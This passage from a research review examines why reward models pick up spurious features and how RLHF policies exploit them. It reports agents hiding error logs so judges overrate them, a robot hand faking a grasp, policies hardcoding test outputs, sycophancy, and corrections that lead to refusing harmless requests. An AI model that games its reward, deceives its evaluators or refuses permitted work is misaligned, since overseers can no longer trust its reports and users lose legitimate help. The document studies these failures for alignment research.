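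There is no independent standard for judging the quality of rewrites, and Reber and colleagues mostly judged it by reading them. Their vowel test suggests a useful further check, which is to strengthen an artificial correlation in the data and see whether the estimate changes. Even a sound estimate describes only how the reward model responds, not whether people respond the same way or how a policy trained on the reward would behave.

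### Looking for features inside the reward model

Rewriting can test only properties that somebody has already thought of, whereas sparse autoencoders are meant to find features that nobody has specified in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent a model's internal activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of which are zero at any moment. Researchers hope that each number corresponds to one recognizable concept, which would give text something like the robot's named inputs.

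*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model, so that each score can be traced to a small number of features. *SAFER* (2025) looks for features whose activity differs most between chosen and rejected responses, then keeps those that GPT-4o rates as highly relevant to safety. This selection relies on correlation, so it can pick a feature that only accompanies what the reward model uses, as joint speed accompanied good runs in the robot data. *SAFER* therefore also tests its features by using them to corrupt and clean preference data.

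*Preference Instability in Reward Models*, from May 2026, uses autoencoders with 16,384 features to study why small edits reverse a reward model's choices. The researchers trained a small classifier to tell original pairs from edited pairs that had reversed the choice. On GPT-4o's paraphrases, the classifier was right 94.6% of the time with the autoencoder's features, but only 50.9% of the time with the reward model's raw activations. The paper concludes that the autoencoder separates stable features from unstable ones that are almost inseparable in the raw activations.

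The comparison may exaggerate this advantage. The researchers averaged the raw activations over all the words in a response, which can weaken a strong reaction to a single word. They extracted the autoencoder features word by word before averaging, which could preserve more of that reaction.

The classifier may also have learned to recognize GPT-4o's writing style, since that model wrote all the edited paraphrases. When Claude wrote them instead, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5%. This is still well above the 53.5% for raw activations, so the classifier had learned something more general, but it also seems to have relied partly on a spurious feature.

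To find out whether the features actually caused the reversals, the researchers suppressed 200 of them and counted how many choices became correct again. They also tried 200 features chosen at random. These results are for a reward model that other researchers had deliberately trained to reverse its choices when a trigger word appeared in the prompt:

| Type of edit | Selected features | Random features |
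|---|---|---|
| Trigger word | 95.1% | 14.1% |
| Added reassurance or warning | 50.4% | 27.0% |
| Paraphrase | 35.4% | 34.8% |

The selected features clearly matter for the trigger word, and to some extent for the added phrases. For paraphrases, they did no better than random features, even though features from the same autoencoder were very good at detecting paraphrases. A feature can therefore detect a problem very well without being a useful place to intervene. Suppression can also do damage elsewhere, as in one reward model built on Qwen3-4B, where it lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to 59.6%.

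Feature labels are another weak point. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders can get similar interpretability scores on a trained language model and on one with random weights. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well at editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that the reward model has learned the concept.

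*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports more encouraging results, with some of its measures clearly separating trained autoencoders from untrained ones. However, the tests used images with known concepts. For text, someone would first have to annotate properties such as truthfulness, which brings back the problem the autoencoder was supposed to solve.

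### Causes that the human judge can't see

These tools examine the reward model, so they can miss a problem in what the labeller could observe. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study judges who see only part of what an AI system did. In their model, the judge forms a belief about the rest and prefers the behaviour with the higher expected value under that belief. A reward model trained in the usual way then learns to score behaviour by how good it looks to the judge.

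In their main example, an agent installs software and a judge reads the log. The agent can use a command that hides error messages, so a silent log may mean that it hid a failure or that it never tried. Suppose the true reward is 0 for not trying, −2 for a failure with a visible error, and −4 for a failure with a hidden error. A judge who thinks 10% of silent logs hide a failure will value a silent log at −0.4. Hiding the error then raises the learned reward by 1.6 and lowers the true reward by 2. The judge would prefer the visible error only if they thought more than half of silent logs hid a failure.

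Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the policy gains by making the judge overestimate it. They also describe overjustification, in which the policy gives up some true reward to avoid being underestimated. For example, if the judge distrusts silent logs, the agent may learn to produce long, detailed ones that the user would rather not read. They prove that, when events fully determine what the judge sees, a policy that is optimal under the learned reward but not under the true one must show at least one of these faults, compared with a truly optimal policy that scores lower under the learned reward.

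Overjustification could be another cause of length bias. A long answer may reassure a judge who can't check the work. Double rewriting could detect the resulting preference for length, but couldn't show that the judge's limited view caused it.

The feeding robot was the opposite case, because the labels depended on the food but the reward model's inputs left out the food counts. Such labels are partly unpredictable from the reward model's inputs unless another input can stand in for the missing one, and supplying the missing input should help. When the judge is the one lacking the information, the reward model can predict every held-out label correctly and still be wrong. Giving the model more inputs won't help then, because the labels don't depend on what the judge couldn't see.

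Knowing exactly what the judge believes may not be enough either. In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same to the judge whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. Comparisons can therefore determine only the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each is. If the judge thinks they are equally likely and the average is 5, then values of 5 and 5 fit the labels as well as 0 and 10. As in the two-feature calculation, even unlimited comparisons of the same kind couldn't distinguish these possibilities.

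Lang and colleagues tested a method that accounts for the judge's beliefs in four small simulations. The standard method failed in all four. The new method found the best policy in three, although the researchers attribute one success to luck because the data left the reward ambiguous. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors. The judges were simulated and the method was given their exact beliefs, so these tests show that the mechanism works as the theory predicts but not how common it is in practice.

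The main robot benchmarks can't show this fault, because the formula that labels the runs has access to the whole simulation. But robots trained by people can have it. Lang and colleagues mention an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that people mistakenly thought it was grasping the object. A second camera angle could have revealed the mistake. Judges of language model agents may have a harder task, since a log can run to thousands of lines and they may not have time to read it all.

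## What optimization does with a reward model's errors

A reward model's errors do little harm until a policy trains on its scores. Then an error that hardly mattered in the comparisons can come to dominate what the policy does.

### From a small weight to a large change

After each update in reinforcement learning, a typical response resembles the highest-scoring responses from the previous round, and the new highest-scoring responses are ones that were rare or absent when training began.

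Suppose a reward model gives a small positive weight to length, and the lengths of the answers in its training data follow a normal distribution. Once the policy's average answer is 2 standard deviations longer than the training average, only about 2,300 in 100,000 training answers are at least that long. At 4 standard deviations, about 3 in 100,000 are. If the reward model misjudges answers of that length, its training data contain almost nothing to correct it.

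The harm from a false weight depends partly on how far the policy can push the feature, as with the spinning robot arm. A robot's score also adds up over many steps. A weight of 0.01 on speed adds 0.01 points for one step at a speed of 1, but 50 points for 100 steps at a speed of 50.

A language model has less room than a robot to exploit a spurious feature. An answer has a maximum length, the reward model usually scores it once, and an answer that already consists of bulleted lists can't add many more. If training includes a KL penalty, it also limits how far the model moves from the reference policy. Robot policies trained from random weights don't have this limit.

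### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let p0(y) be the reference policy's probability of response y, p(y) the trained policy's probability, and r(y) the score. Training maximizes

```
Σ p(y)·r(y)  −  β · Σ p(y)·ln( p(y) / p0(y) )
```

Now define a new distribution q, where Z is the constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1:

```
q(y) = p0(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z
```

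Solving this for r(y) gives β·ln(q(y)/p0(y)) + β·ln Z. If we put that into the objective, the terms with p0 cancel and leave

```
β·ln Z  −  β · KL(p ‖ q)
```

Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore q, the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(r/β). When β is 0.1 and one response scores 0.1 points higher than another, the reweighting multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7. A 1-point difference multiplies it by about 22,000.

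Suppose a spurious feature z follows a standard normal distribution under the reference policy, and the reward model gives it a weight of 0.2. With β at 0.1, the reweighting factor is exp(2z):

```
exp(−z²/2) · exp(2z)  ∝  exp( −(z − 2)²/2 )
```

The result is a normal distribution with the same spread and a mean of 2. The feature's mean has moved by 2 standard deviations, which gives a KL divergence of 2²/2 = 2 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). If answers averaged 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, they would now average 300. The learned score rises by 0.4 points, and the penalty subtracts 0.2.

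In general, a weight of w moves the feature by w/β standard deviations, so the penalty never fully cancels a false weight, however small. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. If the reward model's scores were twice as large, the feature would move by 4 standard deviations and the KL divergence would be 8 nats.

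### True reward rises, then falls

A false weight on a harmless feature wastes some of the optimization, but the true reward can still rise without limit. For the true reward to fall, the feature has to do damage when the policy pushes it far enough. Suppose the reward model's score is 0.4x + 0.2z, while the intended reward is 0.4x − 0.2z². Here x is a good property and z is something like length, where both extremes are bad. If x and z are independent and standard normal under the reference policy, the best policies for different values of β give these results:

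| β | KL from the reference policy | Gain in learned score | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.025 | 160 | 8.0 | −6.4 |

The learned score keeps rising, so it gives no warning of the point where the policy starts to get worse.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of this pattern in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. Its scores served as the true reward, and it labelled 100,000 comparisons. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized against the smaller models using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the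 one with the highest score.

True reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gain:

```
best-of-n:                gain = d · (a − b·d)
reinforcement learning:   gain = d · (a − b·ln d)
```

The example with x and z follows the best-of-n formula exactly, where a is about 0.51 and b is 0.08. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

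Larger reward models had a smaller b, so true reward peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at about the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues attribute the b term mostly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. They give the example of a reward model trained only on comparisons where the longer answer was better, which keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

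This setup is closer to the robot benchmarks than to ordinary preference training, because a known reward determined every label. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the difference between what labellers choose and what people want. It therefore measures the effect of a reward model's own mistakes, not the effect of labellers preferring flattery.

The same curve appears in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, and that correcting for length did not prevent the decline. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that optimizing an imperfect reward past a critical point often lowers the true reward in a wide range of environments, so the rise and fall doesn't depend on the policy being a language model.

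### How far the data allow a policy to go

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where the true reward of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution, they prove that no policy can gain more than

```
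σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )
```

K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and p is the share of all responses relevant to a given prompt. The part with K also applies to the worked example, where a KL divergence of 2 nats moved the feature by √(2·2) = 2 standard deviations. No policy could have moved a normally distributed feature further with that much KL divergence.

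The term with M is new and grows very slowly, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence. A policy that diverges further gains nothing more from the data and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n sampling reached. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation, and one based on √M explained 80.3%. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the results support slow growth much more strongly than they support this exact formula. Growth was also slow when noise changed about a third of the labels.

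The theory doesn't cover lasting spurious correlations, because it assumes that responses share no features, so a reward model can't learn a false rule from some responses and apply it to the rest. With a spurious feature such as length, more data could help even less than the formula suggests. The experiments are also limited, because they only selected or reweighted responses from the reference policy and didn't train a new policy.

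### What a KL penalty gives up

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It did not improve the true reward a policy reached at a given KL divergence, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Newer results also show that the penalty limits both good and bad changes. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with and without a penalty as baselines for their own method. In their coding task, the model could either solve the problem or game the visible tests, for instance by hardcoding the expected outputs.

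| | Before reward training | No KL penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% |
| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 |
| Answer length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 |
| Solutions that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% |
| Problems solved on hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% |

The KL penalty removed about 41% of the rise in sycophancy and 26% of the gain in helpfulness, a trade-off many designers would accept. In the coding task, it removed 25% of the rise in gaming but 42% of the gain in problems solved. A KL penalty depends on how unusual a response is under the reference policy, so it can penalize a good solution as heavily as a cheating one.

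### Similar actions, different states

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in control tasks and language model training. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the states and actions of a starting policy. They say reward hacking occurs when optimizing that proxy leaves the true reward lower than the starting policy's. In their traffic simulator, average speed correlates with short commutes under normal driving. Autonomous cars trained to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

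A designer can keep a policy close to its starting point by penalizing differences in the actions it chooses in each state, as the usual KL penalty does, or differences in how often it visits each state and takes each action there. For a language model that answers once, the two are the same, because the state is the prompt and the policy can't change how often each prompt appears in a fixed dataset. Any difference in the visited pairs of prompt and response must come from the responses. This also holds when the model writes one token at a time, because the KL penalties for the tokens add up to the KL penalty for the whole response.

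In control, actions affect later states. Suppose a starting policy steps left or right with equal probability, and a new policy steps right 55% of the time. The KL divergence at each step is only 0.005. After 1,000 steps, the new policy is on average 100 steps to the right of where it began, more than 3 standard deviations from the starting policy's average position. A penalty strong enough to prevent this drift might also prevent useful changes. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty based on actions alone can guarantee a minimum true reward.

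They do prove a guarantee for visited states and actions, using the χ² (chi-squared) divergence in place of KL:

```
gain in true reward  ≥  (1/r) · [ gain in proxy reward − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]
```

Both gains are in standard deviations under the starting policy, and r is the correlation between the two rewards under that policy. χ² penalizes rare behaviour much more heavily than KL does. A response that becomes 1,000 times as likely counts as about 7 in the KL average but about 1,000 in the χ² average.

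The guarantee ensures improvement only when the policy stays close to the reference policy. Suppose the proxy reward is normally distributed and has a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward. If the policy raises the proxy by 1 standard deviation, χ² is about 1.7, and the true reward must rise by at least 0.48. If the policy raises it by 2, χ² is about 54, and the formula allows the true reward to fall by 1.3, even though the KL divergence would be only 2 nats.

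The experiments gave these median true rewards over five runs (the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands):

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
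| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| χ² penalty on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | Same as for actions |

Without a penalty, true reward fell below the starting policy's in all five tasks, so the failure occurred in both domains. The usual remedy, a KL penalty on actions, carried over less well. It helped with the language model and in traffic, but did not clearly improve results in the pandemic and glucose tasks, where a penalty on visited states worked better.

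These results show the penalties at their best, because the researchers report the most successful strength for each one. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to guess that strength. The "true" reward for the language model was itself a larger reward model, and the researchers found that a policy could exploit it too.

Estimating how often a policy visits each state requires a second network. Laidlaw and colleagues kept retraining this network as the policy changed, which may explain why it helped and the frozen classifier used by Tien and colleagues did not. Language model agents that use tools also affect what they see next, so a penalty on actions may protect them less than it protects single answers.

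### Rare errors and heavy tails

Regret is how much less true reward a policy gets than the best available policy, and it can be high even when the reward model's average error is tiny. Suppose ordinary responses have a true reward of 0 and the reward model scores them correctly. One bad kind, which makes up 1 in 10,000 responses before optimization, has a true reward of −5 but scores 10. The average error is 0.0015 points. With β at 1, fully optimizing the policy against the reward model multiplies the odds of the bad kind by exp(10), or about 22,000, so the policy produces it 69% of the time. The average true reward falls by 3.4 points. Lamparth and colleagues list a 2025 paper by Fluri and colleagues among the earlier work on this gap between a reward model's measured error and the results of optimizing against it.

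A KL penalty can fail even more completely if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the reference model. For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². An error above 10,000 then occurs once in 100 million responses. A policy that produces such a response once in 1,000 raises its average score by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats. The other 999 responses are unchanged, so the true reward hardly changes. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same rise in score would require a KL divergence of 50 nats.

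Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true reward of the best policy arbitrarily high. But they note that real errors are probably not independent of quality. In the example with x and z, the damage grows with the same feature that raises the score, and true reward eventually falls even though every feature is normally distributed.

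Their tests of two open reward models mostly suggested light tails. A search for high-scoring token sequences raised the larger model's score from an average of 0.33 to only 2.24, with a sequence that the reference policy would almost never write. Producing that sequence 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy and raise the average score by about 0.02. This helps explain why ordinary training does not produce the high-scoring gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found. The KL penalty for producing it would far outweigh the extra reward. Long or flattering responses incur a smaller penalty because the reference policy already produces them.

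### Does benchmark accuracy predict a good policy?

In the robot experiments, policies failed even when the reward model's test accuracy was above 90%. Language model developers have a similar problem when they choose reward models by benchmark score. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, a higher score on the original RewardBench was associated with worse results when language models were trained on their rewards.

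Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, and found that across 113 reward models, its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance when each reward model picked the best of 16 responses. Picking the best of 16 is mild optimization. The KL divergence from the original policy is at most about 1.8 nats, and every response still comes from that policy.

The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models. Very low scores were a warning sign, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some top-scoring reward models did badly because they had a different base model or different training prompts from the policy. An accuracy score does not measure whether a reward model suits a particular policy.

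In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give an example closer to the robot failures. They studied generative reward models, which write an assessment of two responses before choosing one. Two such models had nearly the same accuracy on three benchmarks, but a policy trained with Qwen3-14B as its reward model kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though its reward kept rising. The researchers then used Gemini 3 Pro to check how often a reward model made the correct choice for a wrong reason, such as praising a response for its bulleted list when it was better for being kinder.

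| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B / RRM-32B | Correct choices with a wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% / 74.7% | 40.0% / 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% / 88.5% | 20.1% / 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% / 65.1% | 36.9% / 62.4% |

Across all the reward models used for training, plain accuracy correlated with policy quality at only 0.22 to 0.38. When a choice counted as correct only if the reason was also right, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. These figures come from a handful of reward models, some of which had been trained to give better reasons. On HelpSteer3, the accuracies were also within about three points of each other, which is little variation from which to estimate a correlation. A model's written reason also may not reflect how it chose. All six policies in the main comparison scored higher on average than the starting model, so collapse was not the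 usual outcome.

Better benchmarks may close part of the gap. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores track the results of both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning more closely than other benchmarks do. But two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically, and so have the same accuracy, can still produce different policies, because the best policy under a KL penalty depends on how much higher one response scores than another. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed only on a fixed set of test responses can establish that a bias correction has worked.

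## Which remedies carry over from robots to language models

Every remedy for a spurious feature adds information that the original comparisons lacked, such as which input is irrelevant, how several policies perform when tried out, or why someone made a choice. This information is often easy to get for a simulated robot but hard to get for text, so whether a remedy carries over depends largely on which information it requires in advance.

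| Remedy | Robots and games | Text | What someone must know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature | Delete an input | Subtract the feature's estimated effect from the score | Which feature is spurious |
| Search for the causes | Try policies that ignore different inputs | Switch off features inside the model | How to separate the features, and how to recognise success |
| Improve the comparisons | Choose the most informative runs | Rewrite responses | Which changes leave quality the same |
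| Ask for the reason | Record gaze or short explanations | Give the reward model reasons or criteria | That the stated reason is the real one |
| Build in invariance | Hide random objects during training | Penalize dependence on the feature | Which feature should never matter |

### Deleting an input and correcting a score

A robot experimenter can delete a distractor from the list of inputs. For text, designers often estimate how much a feature such as length adds to the score and subtract that amount:

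```
corrected score = score − g × length
```

Here g is the slope of the score against length in a set of test responses, with the other measured features held fixed. After deleting an input, the network must learn from the remaining inputs. Subtraction leaves the rest of the reward model unchanged, and g may be wrong for the responses that a policy later writes.

Neither operation fixes a relevant feature that the reward model has learned in the wrong form, so removing the distractors did not help the feeding robot. Similarly, subtracting a fixed amount per word penalizes a useful explanation as heavily as padding.

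### When one bias replaces another

Correcting one feature can also change others, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. To define it, they compare a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original reward. They look at the true reward and at the spurious features that the correction did not target:

| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
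|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They demonstrated harmful substitution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters. Its reward was the score from Skywork-Llama-8B minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The team trained four policies at each setting:

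| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

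The length penalty shortened the answers, and multiple-choice accuracy stayed about the same. But on open trivia questions, the policy was wrong much more often and slightly more confident. Ordinary reward training without the penalty caused neither change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty had these effects because it discouraged hedging. Reward models already give hedged answers lower scores, and hedges add length, so dropping them raises the policy's reward in two ways when length is penalized.

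This explains only part of the result. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but 15 of the 19 added points come from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The team did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the loss of accuracy. The 41% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%. The penalty was severe, too. At the highest setting, it subtracted 8 points per 100 tokens, while the same reward model gave GPT-5's answers an average of only 17.5 points in the gibberish experiments. Still, the correction changed length as intended and made the policy worse in a way that the multiple-choice test missed.

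Lamparth and colleagues also cite Miao and colleagues, who applied the same kind of penalty to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The penalized policy still got worse late in training, and its remaining fault was excessive caution, such as refusing harmless requests. Miao and colleagues showed this only with examples and did not measure it against a policy trained without the penalty.

In Reacher, Tien and colleagues removed all eight distractors at once, so no listed distractor remained to replace another. The designer of a text reward model can't do the same without a complete list of distractors, and no such list is available.

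### Why test scores cannot certify a correction

Lamparth and colleagues prove that test data can't establish whether a correction worked, using an example with three features. We can call them length, confidence and quality. The reward model's score is the sum of all three, while the true reward is quality alone. The features are uncorrelated in the test data. The correction subtracts length, leaving confidence plus quality, and this determines the result of every possible measurement on the test data.

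But the features may be correlated in the answers of the reference policy. If they are normally distributed, removing the reward for length changes the average of every other feature in the best policy by

```
change = −(correlation with length under the reference policy) / β
```

in standard deviations. With β at 1, four reference policies lead to four different outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
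|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases produce the same test results, so even someone who knows the true reward of every test response can't use those results to tell the cases apart.

The definition is broad enough to count any change in an untargeted spurious feature, so harmful substitution in this example involves a fall in confidence. Confidence can also change while its weight in the reward stays the same. If short answers tend to sound more confident, a length penalty will raise confidence just by making answers shorter. That may be all that happened to confidence in the Llama experiment, so it could be misleading to describe optimization "pressure" as moving from one feature to another.

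A length penalty could also encourage a model to agree with users. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Responses that an AI judge labelled as endorsing the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. However, the Llama experiment found no significant change in a different measure of sycophancy.

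The proof assumes that the test data come from somewhere other than the reference policy, as benchmark data usually do. A designer who draws the test responses from the reference policy and knows β can estimate what the trained policy will do by weighting each response by exp(score/β). The estimate is unreliable when training favours responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a designer can tell the outcomes apart by measuring the true reward and every spurious feature under the trained policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it shows what to measure. A robot experimenter can take these measurements in a simulator. A language model designer needs a trustworthy judge of text quality and a list of spurious features, and even then can rule out substitution only among the features on the list.

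### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting. Twelve others reported better policies but did not measure enough of the other spurious features. The remaining thirteen did not isolate or measure the effect on the true reward. None of the 30 measured the confidence of the resulting policies. Many of the methods may still have worked, since the survey mainly documents missing measurements.

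Two of the five failures come from the team's own tests, in which five reward models each picked the best of 64 answers. One method, a calibration by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. Across answers to all the open-ended prompts, this cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average size rose from 0.10 to 0.12. The second result matters more because the reward model chooses among answers to one prompt. On school maths problems, the calibration lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

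The probe-based correction by Fein and colleagues, which removes a direction from the reward model's activations, did better. For four of the five reward models, the answers chosen with the correction beat those chosen without it, winning up to 54.4% of the time in a comparison that adjusts for length. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, they won only 46.2% of the time. A designer could not have predicted this exception from the correction's effect on length bias, because the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt moved towards zero in all five models.

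### Searching for the causes by trial

When nobody knows which inputs are irrelevant, an experimenter can try ignoring different ones. De Haan and colleagues propose a way to do this in behavioural cloning. Each of n inputs either is or isn't a cause of the demonstrator's action, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, and they train one network to handle all of them. During training, a random mask sets some of the inputs to zero, and the network receives the mask together with the remaining inputs. Afterwards, the experimenter can choose a mask to make the network act as if only the unmasked inputs were causes.

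They then search for the best mask in one of two ways. One is to run the policy under various masks and use linear regression to estimate how much each input adds to the total reward. The other is to find the situations where differently masked policies disagree most and ask the expert what to do in them. The regression makes the search practical because it needs only one weight per input, whereas 30 inputs allow about a billion masks.

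In MountainCar and Hopper, where the team had planted the previous action as a cue, both kinds of search found the true causes. The search that used trial runs took tens of episodes. The search that queried an expert needed far fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method that asks an expert to label situations the policy reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper for similar results.

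For the Atari games, another network first compressed the screen into 30 or 50 numbers. With trial runs, the policy then did as well in Pong and UpNDown as one trained on the same kind of compressed input without the planted cue. Expert queries did not work in these games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because policies that agree more with the expert don't always earn more reward.

The method also needs causes and distractors to be in separate inputs. When the team mixed MountainCar's three inputs with a random rotation, the reward fell from −137 to −145 after trial runs and from −140 to −165 after expert queries.

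A language model's activations are more like the rotated inputs, because they mix many properties. Sparse autoencoders might separate these properties. Lamparth and colleagues report that a 2026 method by Song and colleagues, which uses autoencoder features to adjust rewards, improved the policy in every combination of models and data tested. But if an autoencoder's features don't correspond to truthfulness or tone, a search over those features won't find the right causes.

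The trial runs also used each run's true reward, which a designer who relies on preferences doesn't have. People could instead rate policies trained with different features switched off. This might work for distractors, but people who like flattery would probably also rate the flattering policy highest.

### Choosing or writing better comparisons

Better comparisons can separate features in the data, so no one has to separate them inside the network. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* introduces IMPEC, a method for choosing which runs a person should rank. Its reward model keeps a probability distribution over its weights. IMPEC starts with a set of random comparisons, then repeatedly picks the run whose rank is expected to reduce the uncertainty about those weights the most. The person compares this run with a few others to place it in a ranked list.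 The run's position shows how it compares with every other run on the list, so a full ranking of 30 runs yields 435 comparisons.

IMPEC raised the average return from 12.90 to 18.13 in the grid-world task Empty and from 8.70 to 17.65 in Lava, with the same budget of 300 questions. In the separate test of 25 runs, it failed twice, while the standard method failed six times. The p-values for these three results are between 0.08 and 0.10, so the evidence is fairly weak. The ranking seems to matter, because choosing informative comparisons without it also led to six failures.

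Ranking would be harder with text. Placing a response in a list of 30 takes about five comparisons. If each label has a 75% chance of being right, all five will be right only 24% of the time, and a misplaced response produces many wrong comparisons. The grid-world tests had little label noise, and the researchers acknowledge that noise could be a problem. Annotators would also need many responses to the same prompt, since scores for different prompts are not directly comparable.

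IMPEC can only choose from runs that already exist, so it would not have helped with the coloured cubes, where colour and size never came apart. In text, a language model can write the missing examples. Lamparth and colleagues describe two methods that add such examples to the training data:

- **Robust reward model training (RRM, 2025)** adds pairs that include responses to other prompts, much as Singhal and colleagues did, so that style alone no longer predicts the label. When the researchers trained a policy on the resulting reward, its length-adjusted win rate on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2 was 52.5%, compared with 33.5% for the ordinary reward, and its answers were shorter. However, the reward model's own score on reasoning tests fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.
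- **Crome (2026)** starts from a language model's account of the qualities that should make an answer good, and uses it to create new training pairs. Nobody has to list the spurious features. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. When the reward model picked the best of several answers, refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points.

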